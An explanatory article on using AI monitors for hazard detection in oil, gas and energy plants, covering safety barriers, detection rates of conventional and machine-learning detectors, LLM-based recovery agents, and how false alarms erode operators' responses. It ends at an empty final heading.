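# AI safety monitoring in oil, gas and energy plants: assurance and human oversight when automated alarms replace human watch-keeping

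## How are oil, gas and energy plants kept safe, and who keeps watch?

AI safety monitoring in oil, gas and energy plants uses machine learning to detect or predict hazards such as leaks, fires, failing equipment and unsafe acts. A system that does this, called an AI monitor, either warns people or acts on the hazard itself. It takes over part of watch-keeping, the continuous human task of looking for signs of danger from a control room or on patrol.

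Refineries, fuel depots, gas terminals, offshore platforms and power stations take a similar approach to safety. Their designers assume that any one safeguard will eventually fail, so they put several between a fault and an accident. Each safeguard is usually called a barrier, or a layer of protection. *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), published by the Norwegian petroleum regulator PSA (now Havtil), defines a barrier broadly as a technical, operational or organisational measure that identifies dangerous conditions, stops a sequence of events or limits the damage. PSA counts people and the actions they must take as parts of a barrier, alongside the valves and sensors. It published the 2017 text partly because its inspectors had found that companies concentrated on the equipment and identified the human part only to a limited extent.

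### One hazard and its barriers

An overfilled storage tank shows how the barriers follow one another. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) gives a worked example. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), produced the guidance with industry and trade unions after petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in 2005 and the vapour exploded. The example tank is 20 metres high, holds 10,000 cubic metres and has a roof that floats on the liquid. Liquid can arrive at 1,200 cubic metres an hour, which raises the level by four centimetres a minute. At 19.5 metres the floating roof strikes a stiffening spar, damaging the tank.

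Under normal control, the control-room operator, who supervises the process on screens and responds to alarms, uses the control system to stop the flow when the level reaches 19.02 metres. If that fails, the liquid reaches 19.22 metres about five minutes later and a high-level alarm sounds, signalling a condition that needs a timely response from the operator. HSE warns crews never to use this alarm as their routine cue to stop filling.

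The operator now has another five minutes. HSE divides the response into four steps: observing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning what to do, and acting. Observing is quick if someone is present and other alarms do not hide this one. Diagnosis takes longer, especially for people who have never faced the situation, which may be most people on a well-run site. The operator may then act by clicking to close a remote valve, or by radioing a colleague who has to put on protective equipment, walk to the tank and find the right handwheel. HSE also allows for hesitation, since an operator may fear criticism for shutting down an operation. In another HSE example, a company timed its emergency exercises and settled on ten minutes for each stage.

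When the liquid reaches 19.42 metres, a safety instrumented system takes over. This is a set of sensors, logic and valves, separate from normal control, that automatically brings the process to a safe state. A second level sensor, independent of the first, triggers a valve to close. HSE allows two minutes for the flow to stop, including the time to close another valve from the control room if the first does not move. At full flow, the liquid takes twelve minutes to rise the 48 centimetres from the intended stopping point to the level at which damage occurs. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2023) recommends the same combination of level gauge, high-level alarm and automatic overfill protection.

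A relief device is the next barrier in many plants, though it does little for this tank. Too much liquid or a blocked outlet can drive up the pressure in a closed vessel such as a distillation column, which separates a mixture by boiling point. A relief valve opens at a set pressure and vents the contents, ideally to a flare or another safe place, without software or a human decision. A storage tank at atmospheric pressure has only small vents in its roof, and when a fixed-roof tank overfills, the liquid tends to escape through them.

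Once liquid has escaped from the tank, the remaining barriers can only limit the harm. Gas detectors, cameras or people have to detect the spill. The bund, a wall around the tank, catches the liquid, and firefighting and evacuation follow. HSE says a bund does not stop a vapour cloud from forming. For an explosion like Buncefield's, HSE advises assessors to assume that anyone within 250 metres of the tank will die unless they are inside a building designed to withstand the blast. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the barriers that work before a spill.

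### What a barrier is worth

HSE counts a safeguard as a barrier in a risk calculation only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective safeguard detects the danger, determines what to do and does it in time. It must also be independent of the other barriers and of whatever started the trouble, and auditable so that someone can check that it still works. A high-level alarm is not effective by itself. The barrier is the whole loop of sensor, alarm, operator and valve.

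Engineers express the strength of a barrier as its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. One divided by the PFD is the risk reduction factor (RRF). A barrier that fails one time in ten has a PFD of 0.1 and an RRF of 10. For automatic safety functions, international standards group these values into four safety integrity levels (SILs), which The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) sets out for functions that act only on demand:

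| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The figures matter because analysts multiply them. In an HSE example, someone performs a task once a week with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a particular error, which makes 0.52 errors a year. Suppose the error starts an overfill, the alarm and its operator fail one time in ten (about the best the standards allow analysts to assume for an ordinary alarm), and an automatic trip fails one time in a hundred. The expected rate is then 0.52 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00052 overflows a year, or about one every 1,900 years.

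That calculation holds only if the barriers fail for unrelated reasons. Havtil explains independence as a requirement that several important barriers should not fail or weaken at the same time. If the level gauge sticks, an alarm that relies on the same gauge will not sound. Similarly, in the simplest form of analysis, HSE gives no credit for an operator's response to an alarm if that operator's own mistake started the event. Removing the alarm from the example above for that reason changes the estimate from one overflow in 1,900 years to one in about 190.

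Even well-separated hardware shares causes of failure, and an example from The 61508 Association, a British-based group of companies that promotes the functional safety standards, shows how much this reduces protection. An automatic shutdown system has three pressure sensors, a logic unit and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. Technicians test everything once a year, so a hidden fault goes undetected for half a year on average. On the Association's failure data and formulas, a single valve would fail in about one demand in a hundred, and two valves with nothing in common would both fail in about one in 8,000. But the Association assumes that one dangerous fault in ten strikes both valves together, through a shared cause such as dirt or a maintenance error, so the pair would fail in about one demand in 950. The complete system has a risk reduction factor (RRF) of 777. This drops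 to 295 once the calculation includes a further allowance for shared faults among the sensors and accounts for defects that the yearly tests miss.

Alarms can also sound when there is no hazard. Setting the tank's high-level alarm closer to the normal fill level gives the operator more time to respond, but a surge in the liquid or some thermal expansion will then set it off needlessly. The PFD measures only dangerous failures, such as missed alarms. The Association's data include a rate of safe failures, which can cause needless shutdowns, but its formula for the PFD leaves that rate out. A detector can therefore have a very good PFD while sounding false alarms all day, which is a serious gap in the measure when a barrier depends on someone responding.

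### Who keeps watch

A shift usually divides the work between the control room and the plant outside. O*NET OnLine's *Petroleum Pump System Operators, Refinery Operators, and Gaugers*, an entry in the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists "board operator" and "outside operator" among the job titles. The board operator works in the control room, using panels to regulate temperature, pressure and flow, following trends and answering alarms. The outside, or field, operator patrols the units, checks tanks, and starts pumps and opens valves by hand. O*NET OnLine also lists checking that meters work properly and that products pass through the right ones as part of the job. The two operators depend on each other because the board operator sees the whole process but only through instruments, while the field operator sees a small part of it directly.

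A fixed sensor measures one quantity at one point, but a person on patrol can notice something that no one thought to measure. AIChE (2015) describes an operator who saw the wall of an uninsulated steel tank appear to move; when the crew emptied the tank, they found severe corrosion and thinning. Another operator heard an unusual noise while walking past a pump beneath a distillation column. According to a fuller account (AIChE, 2015), the pump contained metal fragments from corroded supports inside the column, so the noise was a sign of damage in the column. At Buncefield, a driver who smelled petrol pressed the fire-alarm button, which started the fire pumps, according to a chart of the accident from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

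In the control room, a tank level reading that stays flat while a pump is running is within limits and may not set off an alarm, but an experienced operator would suspect that the gauge has stuck or that the liquid is going into the wrong tank. HSE recognises the value of such cross-checks during a fill.

The value of this watchfulness is much harder to quantify. The profession collected these anecdotes because the watching succeeded, and nobody counted the patrols that missed a corroded tank. HSE gives no credit to informal checks, because no procedure requires them and they can change without review. Yet a plant may depend on them heavily. AIChE recounts a hazard review at a site where the level devices on the solvent tanks were in the wrong place. The tanks had never overflowed only because the person who ordered the solvent watched the levels and bought just enough to fill each tank to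 85 per cent, which no procedure mentioned. AIChE concludes that a well-designed automatic shut-off is stronger than a person's habit, which is surely right. But a company that installs an AI monitor and then cuts back its patrols may remove protection that never appeared in its risk calculation, and the calculated risk will not change.

### What an AI monitor leaves to the human

A conventional alarm follows a rule that an engineer wrote, such as "sound when the level passes 19.22 metres". In machine learning, developers instead supply recorded examples, such as images with and without smoke or years of vibration readings from pumps. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until its outputs fit those examples, and the model then assesses new data. Often the output is a score, and someone must choose the score at which an alarm sounds, with the same trade-off between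 false and missed alarms as in the tank. Machine learning can find patterns that nobody knows how to write a rule for, but its weakness is that it depends on the examples. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024), in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a study that the Norwegian risk-management company DNV wrote for Havtil, observe that plants have plenty of data from normal running but little from the faults and accidents that a monitor has to detect.

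Confidence in such a system requires assurance, which means producing evidence that justifies the confidence and keeping that evidence valid. For a shutdown valve, the evidence is a failure rate and a regular test. For a person who is part of a safety barrier, HSE looks for training records, emergency exercises and some equivalent of the valve's functional test. Assurance of an AI monitor requires evidence about both the model and the person who works with it, and that person's task depends on the monitor's role.

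Some AI monitors only give advice. For example, a model predicts which pump will fail next, and an engineer decides what to do. The engineer's job is to check the advice against other evidence and to keep looking for anything it leaves out. Markussen and colleagues warn that a company may use such predictions to justify less frequent maintenance, and an error can then mean that necessary work is never done.

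Other monitors raise an alarm that a person must answer, such as a camera system that reports a possible flame. The operator must then complete the same four steps as for the overfilling tank in limited time, starting by checking whether the flame is real. If the system misses the flame, nothing prompts the operator to start.

A monitor can also act by itself, for instance by closing a valve or stopping a machine. The person then becomes a supervisor, who has to notice a wrong or missing action and take control in time. Markussen and colleagues note that a manual override is not an independent barrier if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI, because one fault can disable both. In 2024 they expected advisory uses to spread first and control functions to follow, with AI staying out of dedicated safety systems in the near future.

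In all three roles, plants usually rely on a human to notice when the AI is wrong. But one reason to install the monitor is that humans watch imperfectly. This is the basic assurance problem, and the monitor can make it worse. *Responsible use of AI in the petroleum industry* (Markussen, 2024), a presentation to a Norwegian human-factors meeting, lists human supervision as a way to reduce risk, but notes that supervision becomes less reliable as the AI system becomes more capable and reliable.

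Suppose, for illustration, that an AI monitor misses one leak in 20 and a person watching unaided misses one in 10. If their failures are independent, together they miss one leak in 200. If the person has come to rely on the monitor and overlooks half of the leaks it misses, together they miss one in 40. That is still better than either alone, but five times the miss rate expected from independent failures.

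HSE's guidance on one worker checking another includes a question that applies almost unchanged to an operator checking an AI monitor: if the person who did the task did not spot the error, what will allow the checker to spot it? A field operator beside a pump may hear or smell something that the model never received as data, but a control-room operator who sees the hazard only through the AI monitor's display has no second source of information.

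## What do AI monitoring systems detect, and how well?

An imperfect AI monitor can be worth installing if it improves on what the plant already has. Conventional detectors miss more than most people outside the industry expect.

### What conventional detectors catch

Most fixed gas detectors on offshore platforms respond when enough gas drifts onto a sensor or across an infrared beam. In *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates*, Hilditch and McNay examined HSE's record of accidental gas releases on UK platforms from October 1992 to December 2015 and found that fixed detectors caught about half of them.

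| Size of release | Releases | Caught by fixed detectors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 152 | 97 | 64% |
| Significant | 1,409 | 770 | 55% |
| Minor | 1,058 | 482 | 46% |
| All | 2,619 | 1,349 | 52% |

When Hilditch and McNay left out the minor releases, the share rose only to 56 per cent. People in the industry often blame the low figure on these leaks, which they say are smaller than the detectors are meant to find. Hilditch and McNay's preliminary review also didn't support the idea that crews usually notice a leak before the detectors can.

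They suspect the layout of the detectors. A traditional rule spaces them five metres apart, because in experiments the flames in a gas cloud six metres across stayed below the speeds that designers feared. In a simulated platform module that followed this rule, detectors caught 62 of 64 leaks, or 97 per cent. Hilditch and McNay also examined 27 areas on 18 real platforms. Only 12 areas followed the rule, and only five of those had detectors covering at least 80 per cent of the floor area. Layout is a plausible cause of the gap between 97 and 52 per cent, but nobody can confirm it because companies do not submit the detector layout when they report a release.

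HSE's guidance, *Acoustic leak detection*, gives a somewhat higher figure of 65 per cent for conventional gas detectors. Both figures exclude leaks that nobody noticed, so the true share is probably lower.

On pipelines, a controller who may be hundreds of kilometres away watches pressures and flows through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. Many liquid pipelines also use computational pipeline monitoring (CPM), which compares the amount entering the line with the amount leaving it, allowing for changes in the amount inside. In *Leak Detection Study*, a report for the US pipeline regulator, Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012) counted who or what first identified releases along pipeline routes between January 2010 and July 2012, excluding releases on the companies' own sites.

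| First to identify the release | Liquid pipelines | Gas transmission pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, CPM or SCADA | 33 | 22 |
| Company staff and patrols | 52 | 52 |
| Members of the public | 45 | 38 |
| Emergency responders | 14 | 4 |
| Whoever caused the damage | 0 | 15 |
| Pressure test or other | 10 | 10 |
| Not accounted for | 43 | 0 |
| Total | 197 | 141 |

The control room and its systems were therefore the first to identify about one release in six. People on or near the pipeline were first in at least 56 per cent of the liquid releases and 77 per cent of the gas releases. Shaw and colleagues credit working CPM systems with identifying 17 of 86 liquid releases, and working SCADA systems with 43 of 152. These counts are too high to match the table, so they probably include releases that the systems helped to confirm after someone else had found them. Detection was also slow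 in some cases. Of 68 liquid releases, 32 led to a shutdown within 14 minutes, but eight took between one hour and almost two days.

Part of the reason is that CPM can only be as accurate as the flow meters, whose errors are a percentage of the flow. If the combined error is 1 per cent, a line carrying 1,000 cubic metres an hour can lose 10 cubic metres an hour without a clear signal. A machine-learning model can learn to tell a leak from the pressure change when a pump starts, but it cannot recover information the meters never recorded. Shaw and colleagues saw more potential in sensors outside the pipe, such as fibre-optic cables, and recommended combining at least two methods that rely on different physical principles.

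Industry bodies disputed the draft of this study. API/AOPL (2012), joint comments from two US oil industry associations, questioned whether methods for liquid pipelines could work on gas, which is compressible. INGAA (2013), the gas pipeline companies' association, reported numerous flaws. The counts come from the companies' own incident reports, which Shaw and colleagues did not check. The counts are also old, and performance may have improved since, because the federal rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Leak detection* required older liquid pipelines to have a compliant leak detection system by October 2024.

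### Learning what normal looks like

A plant's control system stores readings from hundreds of sensors, and an anomaly detector looks for readings that are inconsistent with each other, such as a tank level reading that stays flat while a pump is filling the tank.

To build a monitor that notices this, developers collect data from normal running and scale the measurements so that pressures and temperatures count equally. They then fit a model that estimates each measurement from the others, or from its own recent history. In use, the monitor subtracts the estimate from the actual reading. The difference is called the residual, and the monitor combines the residuals from all the sensors into one score. With N sensors, readings xᵢ and estimates x̂ᵢ, a common score is the average squared residual:

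score = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold, which developers often set at three standard deviations above the average score during normal operation. The method is attractive because it needs no examples of accidents.

Researchers usually test these monitors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a 1993 simulation of a chemical plant. It produces about 50 measurements every three minutes and includes 20 standard faults, such as a sticking valve or a loss of feed. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, compared five methods on it. The best was a set of simple linear models, each predicting one measurement from all the others, which mostly beat two kinds of neural network. The abstract reports detection rates of 80 to 100 per cent for this method. The detailed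 results cover 17 faults, leaving out three that researchers widely regard as undetectable, and show accuracy from 65 to 99.7 per cent, with five faults below 70.

Accuracy is also a lenient measure here, because a standard test run lasts 48 hours and the fault is present for the last 40. If these results come from such runs, an alarm that sounded continuously from the start would be 83 per cent accurate, which is higher than the linear models' accuracy on those five faults.

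A second study by the same research group, *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026), included all 20 faults and tested a neural network that learns which sensors are related. On average, the network had a 0.77 chance of giving a faulty period a higher score than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The chance was between 0.50 and 0.54 for the three "undetectable" faults. It was 0.515 for a change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, although the linear models in the other study had detected that fault with 99.7 per cent accuracy. A monitor's average result can therefore hide a fault that it barely distinguishes from normal operation.

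Published results are hard to rank because studies use different faults, data splits and measures. For example, *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.896, the best of the methods it compares. F1 combines the share of faults detected with the share of alarms that are correct, so it cannot be compared with 0.77 or 99.7 per cent. The two studies by Ammar Khodja and colleagues also do not report detection delays, although a delay of 20 minutes would make a monitor useless for the overfilling tank.

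The three-standard-deviation threshold also produces false alarms. Ammar Khodja and colleagues equate it with 99.73 per cent confidence. If that figure is right, 0.27 per cent of normal readings would exceed the threshold, or about 1.3 false alarms a day at one reading every three minutes. A large plant might run dozens of such models, and people respond less carefully to alarms that are usually wrong.

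Diagnosis, the step after detection, means naming the fault. In the comparison of methods, the best diagnostic model was right 98.76 per cent of the time, but it had been trained on labelled examples of every fault in the test. The researchers, several of whom work at the French energy institute IFPEN, note that real pilot plants typically have no such labels. The graph study also tested whether the network's learned connections could help people trace a fault's cause. A simple correlation found four connections on a list of 22 known physical ones, but none of the ten sensor pairs that the network linked most strongly were on the list, so an operator who treated those links as an explanation of the fault would be misled.

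### From the simulator to the plant

Plants change their feedstock, throughput and products. A monitor trained on one operating condition will flag a planned change as a fault. If developers instead train it on all operating conditions at once, the range it classes as normal becomes so broad that it includes moderate faults. Ammar Khodja and colleagues describe the result as an extreme-event detector. They propose a separate boundary for each operating condition, but have not yet tested that part of their design.

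Independent measurement on real equipment is more informative. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The disturbances imitated a deliberate attack, and each detector could raise false alarms on no more than 0.1 per cent of normal readings. On the simulator, at the second of four severity levels, classical statistical methods detected every instance of six of the seven disturbances, while neural networks detected at least 89 per cent of instances of two. Detection rates were lower at the real facility, by amounts that varied across detectors and disturbances, and the neural networks did worst.

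The two processes share no equipment, so some of the difference may come from the processes themselves. The result is still consistent with Hilditch and McNay's finding that ordinary gas detectors caught nearly all simulated leaks but about half of the leaks in service. A buyer should therefore treat a simulator score as a reason to run a trial on site, and expect a lower score there.

Even a limit of 0.1 per cent of readings can allow many false alarms when readings are frequent. At one reading every three minutes, it allows a false alarm about every two days, but at one reading a second, it allows 86 a day.

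### Cameras, microphones and failing machines

A camera monitor typically uses a neural network trained on images in which people have marked flames, smoke or workers. The network locates anything it recognises in each new image and scores how well it matches. The system usually raises an alarm only after the score has stayed high over several images, which filters out flickers and reflections but delays the warning. Most hydrocarbon gases are invisible to ordinary cameras, but infrared cameras can show them as a moving patch because the gas absorbs particular wavelengths. This works only if the gas differs enough in temperature from the background. To find missing protective equipment, the software first locates a person and then looks for a helmet or vest, so it can report a helmet as missing when a pipe is hiding it.

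Site conditions limit all of these uses. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes a site-wide camera system that alerts supervisors to missing protective equipment and traffic violations. The company reported better compliance and fewer accidents, but also blind spots, duplicate detections and too little network capacity, which forced it to trade image quality against camera position. The published entry gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay, so the claimed benefit is supported only by the company's own report.

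Acoustic detectors pick up the ultrasound produced by gas escaping from a source above about 2 bar. They work within a radius of up to ten metres and don't need the gas to reach them. According to HSE, the usual design filters out frequencies below 24 kilohertz, which removes most audible plant noise. Relief valves, cooling fans and leaking air lines also produce ultrasound, so technicians map the background noise, set the detector to ignore anything quieter, and add a time delay to screen out short bursts. The level has to be high enough to limit false alarms without missing leaks. A machine learning model that classifies sounds can replace the fixed level, but it still can't detect an evaporating pool of liquid, which makes no ultrasound, or gas that remains after a leak has stopped. HSE recommends acoustic detection mainly as an addition to gas detectors and describes the performance data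 as incomplete.

Systems that predict equipment failure work on a longer timescale. They compare a machine's vibration, temperature or oil condition with readings from a healthy machine, or with records of machines that ran until they broke, and estimate the chance of failure or the time left. The useful measures are how many failures the system predicts, how early it predicts them, and how many healthy machines it wrongly flags. Field data seldom show how many healthy machines were flagged, because if a crew replaces a bearing after a warning, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Ammar Khodja and colleagues list forecasting faults several days ahead as future work, even for the simulated plant.

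### Agents that correct the upset

Newer systems can also respond to the problems they detect. Many use large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can generate plans and commands for other software. *OperAItor* (2026) describes such agents for chemical plants. They interpret alarms and trends, look up how the equipment is connected and what the procedures require, draw up a recovery plan and turn it into the commands an operator would give. They aim to correct the problem before the process reaches an automatic shutdown. *From Detection to Action* (2026) adds a check of each plan before the agent carries it out, which matters because a fluent but wrong plan could make the problem worse.

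Language models have had mixed results as detectors. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025), the model described numerical trends well but tended to raise too many alarms, because it lacked knowledge of cause and effect in the plant. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) tackled this by calling the language model only after simpler rules had flagged something suspicious, and by rejecting physically impossible answers. A standard anomaly detector wrongly flagged 273 of the 1,400 periods in a run, or about 19.5 per cent. The combined system raised no false alarms outside the four simulated or staged attacks in the data, but the run was too short to rule out a false-alarm rate of about one in 500.

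The most prominent industrial example is at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, where the petrochemical company Borouge tested an AI control system from the automation supplier Honeywell. Borouge's January announcement, *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), describes a completed proof of concept in a live production environment. Borouge reports potential efficiency gains of up to 20 per cent and potential operating cost reductions of up to 15 per cent. It also says the technology improves process safety, but gives no measurements of the improvement.

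Honeywell (2026) introduced the product as Experion Cognition on 9 June and planned to sell it from the third quarter. The system makes recommendations and automated decisions, and acts on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. Honeywell expects it to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced people run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Honeywell's president for process automation said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production", but according to the same statement, Borouge is still working to demonstrate the technology's potential and assess wider use.

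The only performance figure Honeywell gives is from several pilots, in which the system predicted alarm incidents an average of five to ten minutes ahead. In HSE's tank example, the operator has about five minutes between the high-level alarm and the automatic trip, so a warning five minutes before the alarm would double the time to respond. But an average lead time covers only the incidents that the system predicted. Honeywell does not say how many incidents the system missed, how many predicted incidents never happened, or how often an automated action was wrong.

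### What companies are using

HSE has made the broadest attempt to find out what AI is in use in Britain. Chambers and colleagues asked HSE staff for examples they knew of and ran an anonymous survey, mostly through LinkedIn, from August to November 2024. After removing 47 duplicates, wish-list items and other invalid entries, they had 247 uses in 14 sectors, including 150 from the survey. A language-processing program sorted the descriptions into categories and chose the right broad category for 84 of the 100 that the researchers checked.

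| Broad category | Share of the 247 uses |
|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% |
| Control of plant or equipment | 21.0% |
| Occupational monitoring | 16.2% |
| Maintenance systems | 3.6% |
| Other | 33.2% |

Much of this does not involve spotting hazards as they develop. The largest use, at 25.1 per cent, was writing safety documents such as risk assessments. Computer vision made up 10.1 per cent and drone inspection 6.1 per cent. Some examples apply directly to process plants, including software that detects spills and leaks, sets fill-level limits as conditions change and monitors for overpressure. Transport, construction and manufacturing supplied the most examples, though chemical companies also featured prominently.

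The survey's shares cannot show how common AI is in any industry, so the survey is best read as evidence that a given use exists somewhere. People chose whether to respond, many knew little about the technology, and Chambers and colleagues say the sample is not representative. Nearly a quarter of the computer-vision entries gave "don't know" for the type of AI. The total also depends on what is counted as a use. Harrison, in *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors?*, a law firm's summary of HSE's May 2025 report, gives over 250 "current and potential uses".

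### Rare accidents and missing records

Serious accidents are too rare to provide much training data. The US National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024) counts 174 gas transmission incidents in populated or other sensitive areas from 2010 to 2022, or about 13 a year nationwide. The 2010 rupture and fire at San Bruno, California, accounts for $899 million of the $1,019 million total cost. A model trained on this record would have many examples of lesser failures but almost none of the most serious ones. An individual plant may have no serious accidents in its data, and a neighbouring plant's records come from different equipment and sensors.

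Developers can avoid part of the problem by training only on data from normal operation, or by simulating accidents, but they still have to show that the monitor works. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 95 per cent of serious leaks, a company would need to test it on 59 such leaks without a miss. At the US rate, collecting that many would take more than four years, even with the same monitor installed across the entire network. Staged gas releases can supply more cases, although the offshore figures show how far test results can differ from results in service.

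The main data sources do not show separately how AI monitors have performed in real incidents. HSE surveyed companies about benefits, challenges and potential risks, but did not ask whether a monitor had missed a hazard or contributed to an accident. Respondents said they feared over-reliance, lost skills and workers ignoring frequent warnings. The data on US releases that Shaw and colleagues analysed have categories for controllers, patrols, CPM and SCADA, but not for AI. If an AI monitor missed a leak and a passer-by reported it, the data would record only a discovery by the public.

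## Why do operators stop responding to alarms?

Operators who receive many false or unimportant alarms may respond to later ones more slowly, less often or less carefully, which is called alarm fatigue. Poor alarm settings cause much of it, and a plant can correct those. But even a very accurate monitor for a rare hazard will raise mostly false alarms, because the hazard is absent during nearly all of its readings and any of those readings can trigger a false alarm.

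### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose an AI monitor checks one image a second for flames from each of a plant's 50 cameras, or 4.32 million images a day. If it wrongly reports a flame in one of every 100,000 normal images, it raises about 43 false alarms a day, or 1,300 a month. If the plant has one real fire a month and the monitor catches it, about one alarm in 1,300 is real.

Researchers call the share of alarms that are true the positive predictive value (PPV):

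PPV = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

The PPV depends on how common the hazard is as well as on the detector. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used a simulated quality alarm that caught 80 per cent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones. They raised its PPV from 10 to 90 per cent by making more of the containers faulty, without changing the alarm. On their figures, the faulty share must have risen from about 5 to 82 per cent. The same detector therefore has a lower PPV in a plant where fires are rarer. With one fire a year instead of one a month, only about one camera alarm in 16,000 would be true.

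The obvious remedy is to raise the score at which the alarm sounds, but this also makes the monitor miss more fires. For illustration, suppose that the scores of normal images form a bell curve, that the scores of images with flames form another of the same width, and that their centres are 5.5 standard deviations apart. If the monitor judges each fire on a single image, the choice of threshold has these effects:

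| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Fires missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 432 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 43 | 11% |
| 1 in 1 million | 4 | 23% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.4 | 38% |

Even the strictest setting produces about 21 false alarms for every fire it detects, and it misses more than a third of the fires. Only a better model or better data can reduce both false alarms and missed fires at the same time.

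Monitors usually wait for several high-scoring images in a row before raising an alarm. This prevents fewer false alarms than it might seem to, because errors in successive images are closely related. Sunlight on wet steel that causes a high score in one image will probably still cause one a second later. If the errors were unrelated, requiring two high-scoring images in a row would cut 43 false alarms a day to about one in six years.

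It may still be worth checking every alarm. Checking 43 alarms a day at two minutes each takes about an hour and a half, which adds up to 43 hours for each real fire. Many companies would spend that time to catch a fire early. But someone has to do the 1,300th check as carefully as the first, which is difficult.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who have had many false alarms respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, and the others answered all of the alarms or none.

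This habit, known as probability matching, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are true. If a quarter of alarms are true and a person answers a random quarter of all alarms, they miss three-quarters of the real events and make the right decision only 62.5 per cent of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75 per cent of the time. For the camera system, matching would mean answering one alarm in 1,300, which is almost the same as switching it off.

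In the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students ran a simulated chemical control room. A container of product arrived about every ten seconds, and a red light came on if the alarm system classified it as faulty. The students had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, while also working out orders for chemicals. They had practised with the alarm, and the researchers had told them exactly how often it was right. When one alarm in ten was true, the students ended up responding to about 16 per cent of them. When seven or nine in ten were true, they responded to almost all of them.

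Individual students responded very differently, although their average response rates looked like probability matching. In the groups where no more than half of the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored over 90 per cent of the alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. A plant that measures only its average response rate could miss such differences. A rate of 50 per cent might mean that every operator answers half of the alarms, or that half of the operators answer all of them and the rest answer none.

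Ignoring the alarms was also a sensible choice in this experiment. The students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so they lost as much for reworking a good container as for missing a faulty one. In a plant, a missed fire can cost thousands of times more than an unnecessary check. The experiments are good evidence that people adjust to how often an alarm is right, but weaker evidence of how far a trained operator would discount a fire alarm.

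In the other three experiments, participants could check each alarm against other data before responding, and far fewer ignored the alarms. This held even when Manzey and colleagues made the check more laborious. But when they added another task, people went back to ignoring alarms, according to a review in Schuler (2024), *Navigating Imperfect Automation*. Operators should therefore be less likely to ignore a flame alarm that comes with the camera image than a bare warning light, though the advantage may shrink during a plant upset, when they are busiest.

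### Answering alarms and trusting silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means holding back when it is silent. An operator can show a lot of one and little of the other. In the camera example, fewer than one alarm in a thousand is true, but silence is almost always correct because fires are so rare. An operator who ignores the alarms and trusts the silence is judging both accurately, but hardly ever looks for fires.

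The students behaved in much this way. In the same three groups that ignored so many alarms, every student accepted the green light at least 90 per cent of the time. Students began to override it only in the groups where more than a fifth of the green lights were wrong.

Meyer's account implies that false alarms mainly weaken compliance and missed events mainly weaken reliance. Some experiments support this, but Manzey and colleagues cite others in which false alarms weakened both. In an earlier experiment that Schuler describes, lowering the share of true alarms from 90 to 70 per cent reduced compliance by roughly a quarter. Lowering the share of correct silences from 98 to 93 per cent reduced reliance by the same amount. People therefore seem to react more strongly to misses, provided they find out about them. An operator in a plant with one fire a month has few chances to learn that the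 monitor misses some, which is one reason people may watch less closely once monitoring is automated.

Schuler also pooled results from 22 studies in which people did another task alongside the one with the alarm. For every ten-point rise in the share of true alarms, the rate at which people obeyed an alarm without checking rose by about seven points. People switched from mostly checking to mostly obeying when about 70 per cent of alarms were true. For silence, the switch came at about 60 per cent. The 70 and 60 per cent figures are rough, because only three studies measured how often people checked alarms and only two how often they checked silences.

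### Is there a minimum reliability?

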